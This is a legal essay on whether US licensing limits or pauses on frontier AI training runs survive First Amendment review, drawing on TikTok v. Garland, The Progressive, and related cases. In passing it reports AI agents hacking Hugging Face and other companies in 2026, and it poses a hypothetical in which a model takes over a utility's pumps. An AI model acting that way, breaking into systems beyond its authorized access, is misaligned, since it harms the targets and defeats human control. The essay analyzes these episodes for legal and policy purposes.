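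Another set of Florida cases could produce a firmer answer. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A week later, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported OpenAI's position that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. In late November, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

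Judges have applied *Moody* to social media in ways that could hurt AI developers. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he saw such a feed as reflecting the user's interests rather than conveying a message from the platform. A chatbot's reply likewise depends heavily on what the user typed. But the posts in a feed have human authors, so his reasoning does not settle whether text without a human author is protected. In June a California state judge drew much the same distinction as Conway. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube on the ground that *Moody* did not address harm from a platform's design.

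### Who would hold the right

A chatbot has no rights of its own, so any protection for its output must rest on the rights of the developer, the user who writes with the model, or the person who reads what it produces. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) find some basis for protection in the rights of all three, most of all the reader's, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model generates text. Salib advises the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the defense of California's SB 1047.

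Volokh and colleagues compare a developer with a newspaper publisher. The publisher shapes its paper by hiring reporters and setting procedures, and the developer shapes a model's answers by selecting training data and adjusting the model with human feedback. They admit that a model produces much that its developer never foresaw, and that the comparison may extend protection too far, because a company's decisions about staff and budgets also affect what it publishes and the First Amendment presumably does not protect them all.

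Salib considers that last fact decisive. Developers sell general-purpose models because the models can address any subject, including ones the developers know nothing about, and can voice opinions the developers would reject. He compares developers to parents, whose children's words are not the parents' speech. He argues that a company cannot count as the speaker instead, because its speech rights derive from those of the people in it.

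The best reply is that developers deliberately shape what models say. Some write out principles and train a model to follow them. So a developer has a fair claim that the refusals, tone and political balance it trains into a model are its own speech, but that claim is weak for an answer about chemistry that nobody at the company anticipated.

When a user drafts a letter with a model, edits it and sends it, the letter is clearly the user's speech. Volokh and colleagues compare the model to a camera. Several appeals courts have protected the recording of police officers in public because a recording lets the person who made it speak later, even though pressing the button is not itself speech. Salib agrees that a model can be a tool for speech, but says the government may regulate tools, such as loudspeakers, under less demanding tests. He adds that a model's answer to a question is not the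 asker's speech, just as another person's answer would not be. The user's claim therefore covers only some of what people do with chatbots. It would also be hard to use against a training license, because a user denied a future model could still write with existing ones.

Readers have the best First Amendment claim to a model's outputs. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressee's rights, without deciding whether a foreign government had any. Volokh and colleagues reason that people can learn as much from a model as from propaganda, advertising or the works of dead authors. If a state restricted AI output that criticized the government or discussed abortion, they argue, readers would suffer the same loss whether a person or a model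 wrote the text.

Mark replies that a falling tree does not speak just because someone hears it, and that speech requires intention. The analogy is weak because developers design chatbots to produce sentences that people will understand. Salib gives a better answer, accepting that people have a protected interest in listening, even to a speaker with no rights, but regarding it as secondary to the right to speak. He therefore argues that a law that burdens listening should face intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

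*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), which Volokh and colleagues cite for the right to receive ideas, gives Salib some support. The Court acknowledged that American professors had an interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but still let the government bar him from the country because it had given a legitimate reason. But *Mandel* concerned immigration, where the government's power is unusually wide. A law that restricts outputs interferes with a reader's access to a text, as the law in *Lamont* did, and the reader won that case. An appeals court is therefore more likely to give outputs some protection based on their readers' rights than none, though it might well choose a weaker standard than the one for human speech.

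### Refusing a license over what a model would say

Although the example statute's threshold does not depend on content, its ground for refusal, an "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm", can depend heavily on it.

Suppose the Commerce Department refuses a license because the developer's previous model gave testers accurate written instructions for making a virus more contagious, and officials expect the next model to give better ones. The officials had to read the answers and judge them by subject, and they would not have objected to an essay on how vaccines work. A law that restricts speech because of its topic is content-based, so if the outputs have full protection, the refusal faces strict scrutiny. The developer would also call the refusal a prior restraint, since it would prevent the answers from ever being produced.

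Preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest, so the parties would dispute whether the department had used the least restrictive means. Refusing permission to train deprives readers of everything the model would have produced, including tax advice and poetry, to suppress a small set of answers. The developer would offer to filter those answers, leave certain virology papers out of the training data, or give full access only to vetted biologists. The department would reply that users find ways around filters.

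The developer could cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable, reasoning, as FIRE recounts, that such liability would inhibit the exchange of ideas. The government would cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though it applied more than intermediate scrutiny because the ban depended on what people said. But that ban covered only help given to designated groups, while refusing the license would keep the model's answers from everyone.

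Under Salib's theory, the same refusal burdens only listening and the use of a tool, so the department would probably win. He considers full protection very damaging to safety rules because he thinks effective rules must cover dangerous outputs broadly and early. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues for broad protection but notes that established exceptions, such as the one for defamation, also apply to AI output. Accurate information about virology does not fit easily into any of those exceptions.

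California has already enacted a law, SB 1119, that restricts what chatbots say. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from encouraging minors to kill themselves, claiming to be human, or using "excessive praise or flattery". The law also requires default settings that turn off a chatbot's memory and limit use to two hours a day. FIRE objects to the whole scheme in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. Its objection is much stronger against the flattery rule than against the time limit, because only the flattery rule depends on what the chatbot says.

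### Refusing a license over what a model would do

Now suppose that testers gave the earlier model access to a sealed copy of a water utility's computer network, and the model took control of the pumps without human help. The department refuses a license because the next model could do the same to a real utility. The model's outputs were text of a kind, but they were commands to other machines. No reader received them, the user may never have seen them, and the developer was not using them to communicate with anyone. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but still let the government regulate what the code makes a computer do. The government can also punish a person who types the same commands to break in.

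Such attacks have already happened. In August 2026, the technology policy blog Techdirt described how OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks through other software) had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and how Anthropic's models had done something similar to other companies. It also reported that the Ninth Circuit had ruled that week that, under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer. The ruling was not a First Amendment decision, but it suggests that judges will treat an agent's actions on a network as somebody's conduct, even if they have trouble deciding whose. FIRE, which argues for strong protection of chatbot answers, grants that the First Amendment may apply differently to an agent that acts in the world.

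The developer could still argue that refusing the license restricts speech, since a model that can break into a network can usually also explain to a security researcher how the attack works, and readers would lose that explanation. But the department would have refused the license because of the attack, not the explanation, so the burden on speech would be incidental and would call for intermediate scrutiny at most. An agent might also write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. Although people read those emails, the First Amendment has never protected fraud.

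The wording of a test can therefore decide which standard a court applies. If the department grades a model's written answers to questions about hacking, it is judging the model's words, even though its concern is cyberattacks. Counting the machines the model takes over would judge its actions instead. The department could test biological risk similarly, by checking whether a model can operate an automated laboratory. That test would not cover a model that only advises a person in a laboratory, so the government would still have to defend any restriction on the advice as a restriction on speech. Congress could at least require the department to name the test result behind each refusal, so that a reviewing judge could tell whether the refusal was based on the model's words or its actions.

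## TikTok v. Garland: how a court would test a limit on training runs

To prevent a future harm, a limit on training runs would restrict how companies use their machines, and any loss of speech would be a side effect. The Supreme Court has never reviewed such a limit, but in January 2025 it reviewed a law that restricted a different technology on similar reasoning. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, the Court upheld the law without dissent, even though it could shut down an app with more than 170 million American users.

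### What the Court decided about TikTok

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has operations in China and must give the Chinese government access to its data on request. President Trump tried to restrict TikTok under IEEPA in 2020, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions because they went beyond what the statute allows. In April 2024, Congress passed a law making it illegal, after 270 days, for companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance gave up control of the American operation. The president had to confirm that any sale ended Chinese control, and could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

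TikTok argued that the law amounted to a ban because a sale within 270 days was not commercially feasible, and the government did not contest this. The justices agreed that a ban would burden users' speech. But the law directly regulated only who could control a company, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as a direct regulation of speech. The Court acknowledged that it had no clear framework for deciding when a rule about non-expressive activity burdens speakers enough for the First Amendment to apply. It assumed that the amendment applied and found that the law survived. Justice Sotomayor would have held that the amendment applied, because TikTok curates videos and curation is expressive.

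The Court chose intermediate scrutiny because the law applied regardless of which videos TikTok showed, and the government's main reason for it, keeping Americans' personal data from China, had nothing to do with content. Courts usually distrust a law that names one speaker, but the justices thought TikTok's size and Chinese ownership justified the special treatment. The government also feared that China would secretly alter what users saw, and TikTok argued that this second reason was content-based. The Court did not resolve that dispute because it found that Congress would have passed the law for the first reason alone. Justice Gorsuch seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, but he voted to uphold it regardless of the standard.

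TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. The Court replied that judges owe substantial deference to Congress's predictions, because legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete. Congress's reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including China's long effort to collect data on Americans, was enough even if China had not yet used its power over ByteDance.

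The justices relied only on the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok's lawyers had not seen that evidence and could not answer it. The same problem could arise if the government defended an AI licensing requirement with results from the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. It might have to make some of those results public.

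The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. A license for American AI developers would not involve the foreign adversary or the data collection that justified the TikTok law. American developers also have First Amendment rights, which foreign organizations operating abroad do not. The government could still cite the Court's deference to predictions of harm, but that argument would probably be weaker because the justices linked the deference to foreign policy as well as national security.

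### Whether a computing threshold restricts speech at all

A law can make speech harder without raising a First Amendment question. A New York statute required a one-year closure of any building used for prostitution, and a deputy sheriff found prostitution and public sex at an adult bookstore. The owners objected that the closure would stop them from selling books. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection without applying even intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that any penalty can burden speech, since a person who pays damages has less money left for political advertisements. First Amendment scrutiny applies only if the penalty was imposed because of expressive conduct, or if a law about non-expressive activity inevitably singles out people engaged in expression.

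The standard example of expressive conduct is burning a draft card. David O'Brien burned his in front of a crowd to win support for his antiwar beliefs, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying the cards. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the law protected the administration of the draft and did not depend on O'Brien's message. The Court compared the law to a ban on destroying drivers' licenses and said that conduct does not count as speech merely because someone means to express an idea by it (opinion reprinted by Open Casebook). A developer starting a training run has a weaker claim than O'Brien because the developer has no audience.

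A developer would do better to argue that the threshold singles out speakers. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink used by publications. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few of the largest newspapers paid. The burden fell almost entirely on the press, even though paper and ink are not speech. A threshold of 10^27 operations would likewise affect a few large companies, and most of the models they train at that scale produce text for people to read.

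An important difference is that Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses in general, whereas Congress would be responding to a danger it believes the largest runs create. In *TikTok*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Minneapolis Star* for the principle that a special characteristic of a speaker can justify special treatment. A developer could still win on this point by showing that large runs are no more dangerous than small ones.

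*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) concerned information used as a raw material for speech. Vermont restricted the sale of records showing what individual doctors prescribed and barred drug companies from using them for marketing without the doctor's consent, though researchers could still get them. The state argued that the records were a commodity. The Supreme Court replied that, even if they were, Vermont had withheld them from particular speakers because of what those speakers wanted to say. It compared the law to one that stopped trade magazines from buying ink.

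After *Sorrell*, Congress could not avoid the First Amendment simply by regulating computing power instead of words. A law that barred large training runs for chatbots but allowed them for drug design would closely resemble the Vermont law struck down in that case. The example statute makes no such distinction, and a court that followed *Arcara* strictly could uphold its threshold under the rational basis test.

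I think intermediate scrutiny is more likely, because the bookstore in *Arcara* could sell the same books at another address, while a developer without a license could not lawfully train the same model anywhere in the country. The status of a model's outputs is also unsettled, as the *Garcia* litigation showed, so a cautious judge could assume, as the justices did with TikTok, that the First Amendment applies.

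### The claimed right to compute

Some opponents of a limit on training argue that the First Amendment protects computation itself. *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, considers a hypothetical ban on training or using models above a certain size. The argument is that a cap on computation would restrict expression far more than incidentally, because generative models mainly produce writing, images, music and video. Artists already use AI to make work such as Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised*, which was shown at the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

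The article also presents the counterargument that such a cap would target computation, which is often used for non-expressive purposes. Writing the software for a driverless car may be partly expressive, but running it to steer the car is not. The article does not resolve the disagreement.

The broad version of the right would be hard to limit. Film studios need buildings and newspapers need electricity, yet zoning rules and power rationing do not ordinarily have to pass a First Amendment test. Under *Arcara*, a general rule does not become a speech restriction just because a speaker has to obey it. A narrower right against limits that single out computing for expressive purposes is more plausible, but *Minneapolis Star* and *Sorrell* already provide it. A cap on new training runs would also leave most AI art unaffected, because artists could still use existing models and train smaller ones.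 Montana enacted a Right to Compute Act in 2025, but a state statute cannot limit Congress.

### The example statute under intermediate scrutiny

Under the four-part *O'Brien* test, a law must be within the government's constitutional power, it must further an important interest, that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must restrict speech no more than the interest requires. Later decisions relaxed the last part, so a law fails it only if it burdens substantially more speech than necessary. For comparison with the example statute's license, suppose Congress instead imposed a two-year pause on training runs above 10^27 operations, with no exceptions.

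Both laws should pass the first part. Developers buy chips and sell access to models across state lines, so Congress can regulate the runs as interstate commerce.

The second part depends on evidence of risk. Courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests, as Mark and Scher note, so preventing mass deaths plainly qualifies. The parties would argue about whether large training runs really pose that risk. Mark and Scher expect judges to take the spread of biological weapons more seriously than a loss of human control over AI, which some courts may find too abstract. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give Congress firmer evidence about cyberattacks, although none was a catastrophe.

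The most useful evidence would be tests on models trained just below the threshold. Congress would want to know whether they help an untrained person make a pathogen, whether they can break into a defended network without human help, and how quickly those abilities grow with each generation. Under *TikTok*, Congress could reasonably infer what the next generation might do without waiting for an attack. The government could defend the license by showing only that some runs above the threshold may be dangerous, since the Commerce Department would examine each one. Defending the pause would require evidence that most of those runs are dangerous or that nobody can tell which ones are.

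The pause does better on the third part because it would apply to every large run regardless of what the model might say. Salib and colleagues compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though protesters cannot burn effigies until it ends. The comparison suits a temporary pause well, except that a fire ban applies to the general public and a pause would affect only a few companies.

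A licensing requirement is more vulnerable to challenge as a content-based law, because officials might refuse a license over a model's answers rather than its actions. The Court in *TikTok* gave weight to the fact that the company could not avoid the law by changing its content, whereas an AI developer might win approval by removing virology papers from its training data.

Congress's reasons for passing the law would matter too. If lawmakers cited both the danger of cyberattacks and their dislike of chatbots' political answers, the government would have to argue, as it did about TikTok, that Congress would have passed the law for the first reason alone. Even under *Arcara*, officials could not use a neutral rule as a pretext. Justice O'Connor wrote separately that using a nuisance law to close a bookstore because it sold indecent books would raise a First Amendment question.

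The fourth part is the hardest for the government, because a threshold based on the number of operations would cover some harmless models, such as a large weather model, and miss some dangerous ones. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^26 in two years, a quarter of the 10^27 threshold.

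Missing some dangerous models would not defeat the law, since the Court said in *TikTok* that Congress need not solve a whole problem at once. Restricting harmless models is a more serious fault. A license requirement reduces this problem because the department can approve the weather model, though the developer may have to wait 90 days, nearly a third as long as the nine-and-a-half-month run described earlier. The pause would stop the weather model for two years. Congress could narrow either law by exempting models trained only on weather or protein data and by requiring the department to revise the threshold as evidence accumulates.

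The developer would also propose less restrictive alternatives, such as outside audits, incident reports or tests before release. Under intermediate scrutiny, the existence of alternatives is not enough to strike down the limit. The Court let Congress reject TikTok's proposals for disclosure and limits on data sharing, but it distinguished *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which a state had failed to consider measures that worked elsewhere. The outcome may therefore depend on whether any alternative has a record of success. New York's reporting rules are too new to have one. Tests before release may work well against misuse by customers, but they come too late if someone steals the weights or the company uses a dangerous model internally before then.

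The justices also emphasized that ByteDance could keep TikTok running by selling it. A license similarly allows a developer to proceed once it satisfies the department. The condition does not have to be easy to meet, since the Court upheld the TikTok law even though nobody disputed that a sale within the deadline was infeasible. But it must be genuine. Salib and colleagues think a regulator would fail even this lenient test if it effectively paused development by rejecting safety certifications without reading them, or by purposely setting standards that no developer could meet.

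The license in the example statute would probably survive intermediate scrutiny if Congress compiled good evidence and the department judged models by their actions. The two-year pause is less likely to survive. It would have a better chance if it lasted only as long as the government needed to develop a reliable test, and if any developer whose planned run passed that test could begin at once.

### The example statute under strict scrutiny

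A court could apply strict scrutiny if the department refused a license because of the content a model would produce, or if the court accepted Paradis's view that a language model is itself speech. Paradis compares a law that limits a model's size to one that limits the resolution of an image. His argument covers only language models, and he assumes that a model of protein folding gets whatever protection scientific data get. A judge who agreed with him might therefore apply different standards to a language model and a protein-folding model, even if their training runs were the same size.

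Strict scrutiny would make the government's task much harder, but it could still win. The appeals court in the TikTok case assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Mark and Scher also point out that in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the decision on aid to terrorist groups, the Supreme Court did not require proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Preventing a future harm can thus be a compelling interest. A judge would still want to see how a particular kind of model could cause that harm, and general warnings about AI would not suffice.

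The threshold would need a much closer connection to that harm. Mark and Scher suggest that regulators borrow risk definitions from developers' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. That would help, because a company would struggle to argue that a danger is imaginary after listing it as a reason to restrict its own models. Congress could use the operation count only to decide which runs the department examines, and require evidence of a defined capability before the department refuses a run.

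The government would then have to show why each milder measure would fail. For TikTok, Gorsuch reasoned that warning users would not protect people whose details were in a user's contact list, and that criminal penalties would not deter Chinese agents. This reasoning applies in part to AI. A warning label on a chatbot would not protect people from a pathogen that someone else makes with it, and a terrorist would not obey a ban on misuse.

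The example statute also contains a milder measure than licensing, the power to halt a run for 180 days. A developer would argue that the department could let the run begin, test the model at intervals and stop it if dangerous abilities appear. To justify requiring permission in advance, the government would need evidence that those abilities can emerge between tests, or that a thief could steal a partly trained model before officials acted. Without such evidence, the license requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny.

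The pause would face the same objection, and also the objection that a license is a less restrictive alternative. The government's best answer would be that no existing test can separate safe runs from dangerous ones, so a licensing office would have to guess. But without such a test, officials would also struggle to prove that enough runs are dangerous to justify stopping them all. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium comes close to a classic prior restraint. That overstates the resemblance if the pause covers only computation, since officials would not be judging any particular message in advance. Even so, a two-year pause would be unlikely to survive strict scrutiny on the public evidence available in 2026.

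Before Congress barred TikTok from operating under ByteDance's control, executive officials spent much of 2021 and 2022 negotiating a security agreement with the company and concluded that its proposal was inadequate. Gorsuch relied on that history when he found the law properly tailored. The White House accord of September 2026 could serve as similar evidence in an AI case. If the companies' internal controls and outside auditors prevent serious incidents, developers can cite the accord as a proven alternative; otherwise, the government can show that it tried a milder approach first.

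## United States v. The Progressive: could the government stop publication of AI research?

A pause on large training runs would still let people publish better training methods. These methods need less computation, so each publication would help someone build a more capable model while staying under the pause's computation threshold. To make the pause last, Congress might also forbid publishing them. That would restrict scientific writing, which has a much stronger claim to First Amendment protection than a training run does. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin similarly barred The Progressive from publishing an article because he feared it would help other countries build a hydrogen bomb.

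### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and explained it in an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison. He used unclassified sources, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and experts agreed that his information was accurate. He and his editor thought that citizens needed this information to judge nuclear policy and that official secrecy did not make the country safer. In February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

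The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The act created a category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, it covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to generate energy.

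Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that a document should be secret. Restricted Data is "born secret," meaning it is restricted as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone, and stays so until the government lifts the restriction. Anyone who discloses such data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation commits a crime. The government can also ask a court to forbid the disclosure in advance.

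### The standard from the Pentagon Papers case

Eight years earlier, the Nixon administration had tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for the newspapers. Their three-paragraph joint opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

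The test lawyers usually cite comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, which Justice White joined. Stewart agreed with the administration that some of the documents should stay secret, but he ruled against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this test to the Court's joint opinion, which does not contain it.

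Three other justices in the majority were at least as strict. Justice Brennan required proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. He added that the power of modern weapons might justify suppressing, even in peacetime, information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Black and Douglas would not have allowed the government to restrain the press at all. Five justices therefore rejected any standard weaker than Stewart's, at least where Congress had not authorized an injunction.

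White stressed that last condition. The administration had relied on the president's inherent powers rather than a statute, and White did not say how he would rule if Congress had expressly authorized a limited kind of restraint. He also warned that newspapers might still face prosecution after publication.

### The injunction against the magazine

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren thought the magazine's case differed from that of the newspapers that published the Pentagon Papers. The Papers described events at least three years old, whereas Morland's article described a working weapon, and the government could now rely on a statute. Warren also said that the government had shown little danger from the Pentagon Papers beyond embarrassment, but this understates the harm two of the justices expected. White was confident that disclosure would do substantial damage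 to public interests.

The two sides disagreed about how much of the article was already public. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, stated for the government that the design concepts in the manuscript did not appear in the public literature. According to a statement reproduced in the magazine's archive, *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the bomb's basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. The statement suggested that many competent scientists could infer it from public sources.

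Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because a country would need a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article could save a medium-sized country from mistaken approaches. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. He also recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year.

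Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that people could later correct this error, while wrongly allowing publication could result in nuclear annihilation. He called this the "disparity of risk". The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and journalists, but they did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction on March 26. He found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' weapons programs, and wrote that he could have stopped it even without the statute.

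That finding stretches Stewart's test, which required that damage surely follow. Warren wrote of its "likelihood" and of what the article "could" do for a country that still had to build the bomb. His comparison of risks also has no clear limit, because it could justify censorship over a very unlikely disaster if the disaster were terrible enough. In his defense, a judge who waits for certainty about the spread of nuclear weapons may not have it until another country tests one, and Brennan had left room for an exception involving nuclear war.

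### Why the case set no appellate precedent

In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction. It had learned that two government reports on the bomb had been on open shelves in the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. The government conceded that one of them revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. In his second opinion, Warren held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and found no proof that foreign scientists had read them. He dismissed recent press articles about the bomb as too vague to reveal its design.

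He relied partly on *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), in which an appeals court held that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure. That case concerned a book by former officials, including a CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement. The comparison was weak because Morland had signed no such agreement.

The government abandoned the case after a newspaper, the Press Connection, published a letter explaining how the bomb worked. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of one word, "DISMISSED". The Progressive had planned the article for its May issue but published it in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

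No higher court therefore decided whether the injunction was valid or whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. A government lawyer could cite Warren's reasoning in an AI case, but no other judge would have to follow it. The dispute also showed the practical limits of an injunction. It bound the magazine but could not stop others from working out the same design, and they could infer from the lawsuit that Morland had found something important.

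### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act that would let agencies classify sensitive AI research even if private researchers had produced it. They find no existing statute that allows this and think Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. They favor the policy but expect a court to treat its enforcement as a classic prior restraint and apply Stewart's test.

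In their view, labeling research as classified does not itself restrain publication. The restraint begins only when the government tries to enforce the label, as it did against the newspapers in 1971. Whether this is true depends on how Congress designs the scheme. If researchers had to submit papers for review before publishing, the law would restrain them before any lawsuit, as the encryption license did. A born-secret rule would also deter publication without a court order, because researchers would have to guess whether their findings were covered and could go to prison if they guessed wrong.

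Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research but think it might protect commercial research less. The second point is doubtful because the weaker protection for commercial speech applies mainly to advertising and other offers to sell, and a scientific paper by a company's employees is neither.

The government's main difficulty would be evidence. In 1979 it could point to bombs that had already exploded. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents are evidence about trained models, but to stop a paper, the government would have to prove what readers could do with the method it describes.

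### Who paid for the research, and who promised secrecy

The government has the most control over its own secrets. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. This covers classified work a company does for the Defense Department, but not a training method the company develops with its own money.

Public funding alone does not give officials unlimited power to restrict publication. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial judge struck down a contract term that restricted researchers on a government-funded artificial heart project from publishing preliminary findings. An agency that wants secrecy has a stronger legal case if it classifies the project before work begins and hires people who accept that condition.

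A personal promise of secrecy gives the government a stronger case. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam without the agency review he had agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim in the case that it contained classified information. The same reasoning could apply to a developer's employee who agrees to a similar review in order to see results from the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. With an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the employer can waive it and let the employee publish.

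Researchers who use private money and have promised the government nothing are in the same position as Morland. Only a law like the Atomic Energy Act could make their research secret from the start, and United States v. The Progressive is the only case in which a judge enforced the act's secrecy rule against a publisher.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private research, but only through the patent system. Defense agencies can review patent applications, and if one finds that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year and is renewable. An inventor who violates it can lose the patent rights and face prosecution, while one who obeys can seek compensation. Mark and Scher note that Congress first gave the Patent Office a similar power in 1917. The act would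 not support a general ban on publishing training methods, because a developer can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent.

### A pause that forbids publishing training methods

Suppose that, as part of the two-year pause, Congress also banned publishing any method for training frontier models with less computation and let the government seek injunctions against violators.

The clause would cover far more than the description of one weapon. The same method might improve a translation program, a weather model and a model capable of cyberattacks, so a judge could not find that every paper within the clause would surely cause grave damage. Still, a single result can matter a great deal. Mark and Scher recount that physicists withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy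 water, which they could never get enough of. The physicists had kept quiet voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether the government could silence them. To compel similar silence about AI, the government would need to identify a result of comparable importance.

The government would also have to show that few people already knew the method. Detailed knowledge of hydrogen bombs was largely confined to a few countries' weapons programs, but researchers at competing companies and universities around the world work on AI training methods. Those who change jobs take their knowledge with them. Justice White doubted that an injunction could prevent much harm once many people had the Pentagon Papers, and a judge would have the same doubt about a method that several laboratories already use.

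Publishing most frontier training methods would not cause immediate harm either. A reader would first have to do a large training run, and someone would then have to misuse the resulting model. Warren accepted a similarly long chain of events in the hydrogen bomb case, but a judge who applied Stewart's words strictly would not.

A much narrower restriction might survive. Mark and Scher observe that AI development requires less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, which makes secrecy harder to enforce. The lower infrastructure requirement can also make harm more immediate. For example, a paper might give exact instructions for retraining a freely available model, on one server over a weekend, so that it can shut down electrical grids. If government tests confirmed that the instructions worked and only the paper's authors knew them, a court could reasonably forbid publication of those steps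 until grid operators had fixed the weakness. The government's case would be stronger if Congress had specifically authorized that kind of order.

Even then, the authors could argue that other experts needed the details. Judge Warren saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. That reasoning is less persuasive for AI, because outside researchers may need to know how a developer trained a model before they can check the developer's safety claims.

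Instead of relying on injunctions, Congress could punish publication afterward. White pointed to a law that makes it a crime to publish classified information about government codes. A similarly precise law covering a few dangerous AI methods would avoid Stewart's test for prior restraints, but it would probably face strict scrutiny because it restricts speech based on content. The broad clause would probably fail either test, so Congress should keep it separate from the limit on training. A court could then strike down the publication ban and leave the rest of the pause in force.

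## The wartime closure of gold mines: would a pause require compensation?

A pause that survived a free speech challenge would still leave developers with expensive machines they could no longer use as planned. Developers would argue that the pause is a regulatory taking, and that the government owes them compensation even if it seizes none of their chips. Gold mine owners made the same argument about an order that closed their mines during the Second World War.

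### The gold mines and the coal mine

By 1941 the United States was short of copper and other metals for its defense program, and of the machinery to mine them. Officials classed gold mining as nonessential and gave it the lowest priority for equipment. Copper mines then ran short of skilled workers, and the only reserve was in the gold mines. On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, issued Order L-208. It required gold mines to stop breaking new ore within seven days and to stop everything except maintenance within 60 days. Small mines were exempt, and any owner could appeal on the ground of unreasonable hardship. The board lifted the order on June 30, 1945.

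The owners claimed that the government had taken their right to mine gold for as long as the order lasted. The Court of Claims, which then heard such cases, ruled for six of the owners. It concluded that the board's only purpose had been to stop them from using their mines.

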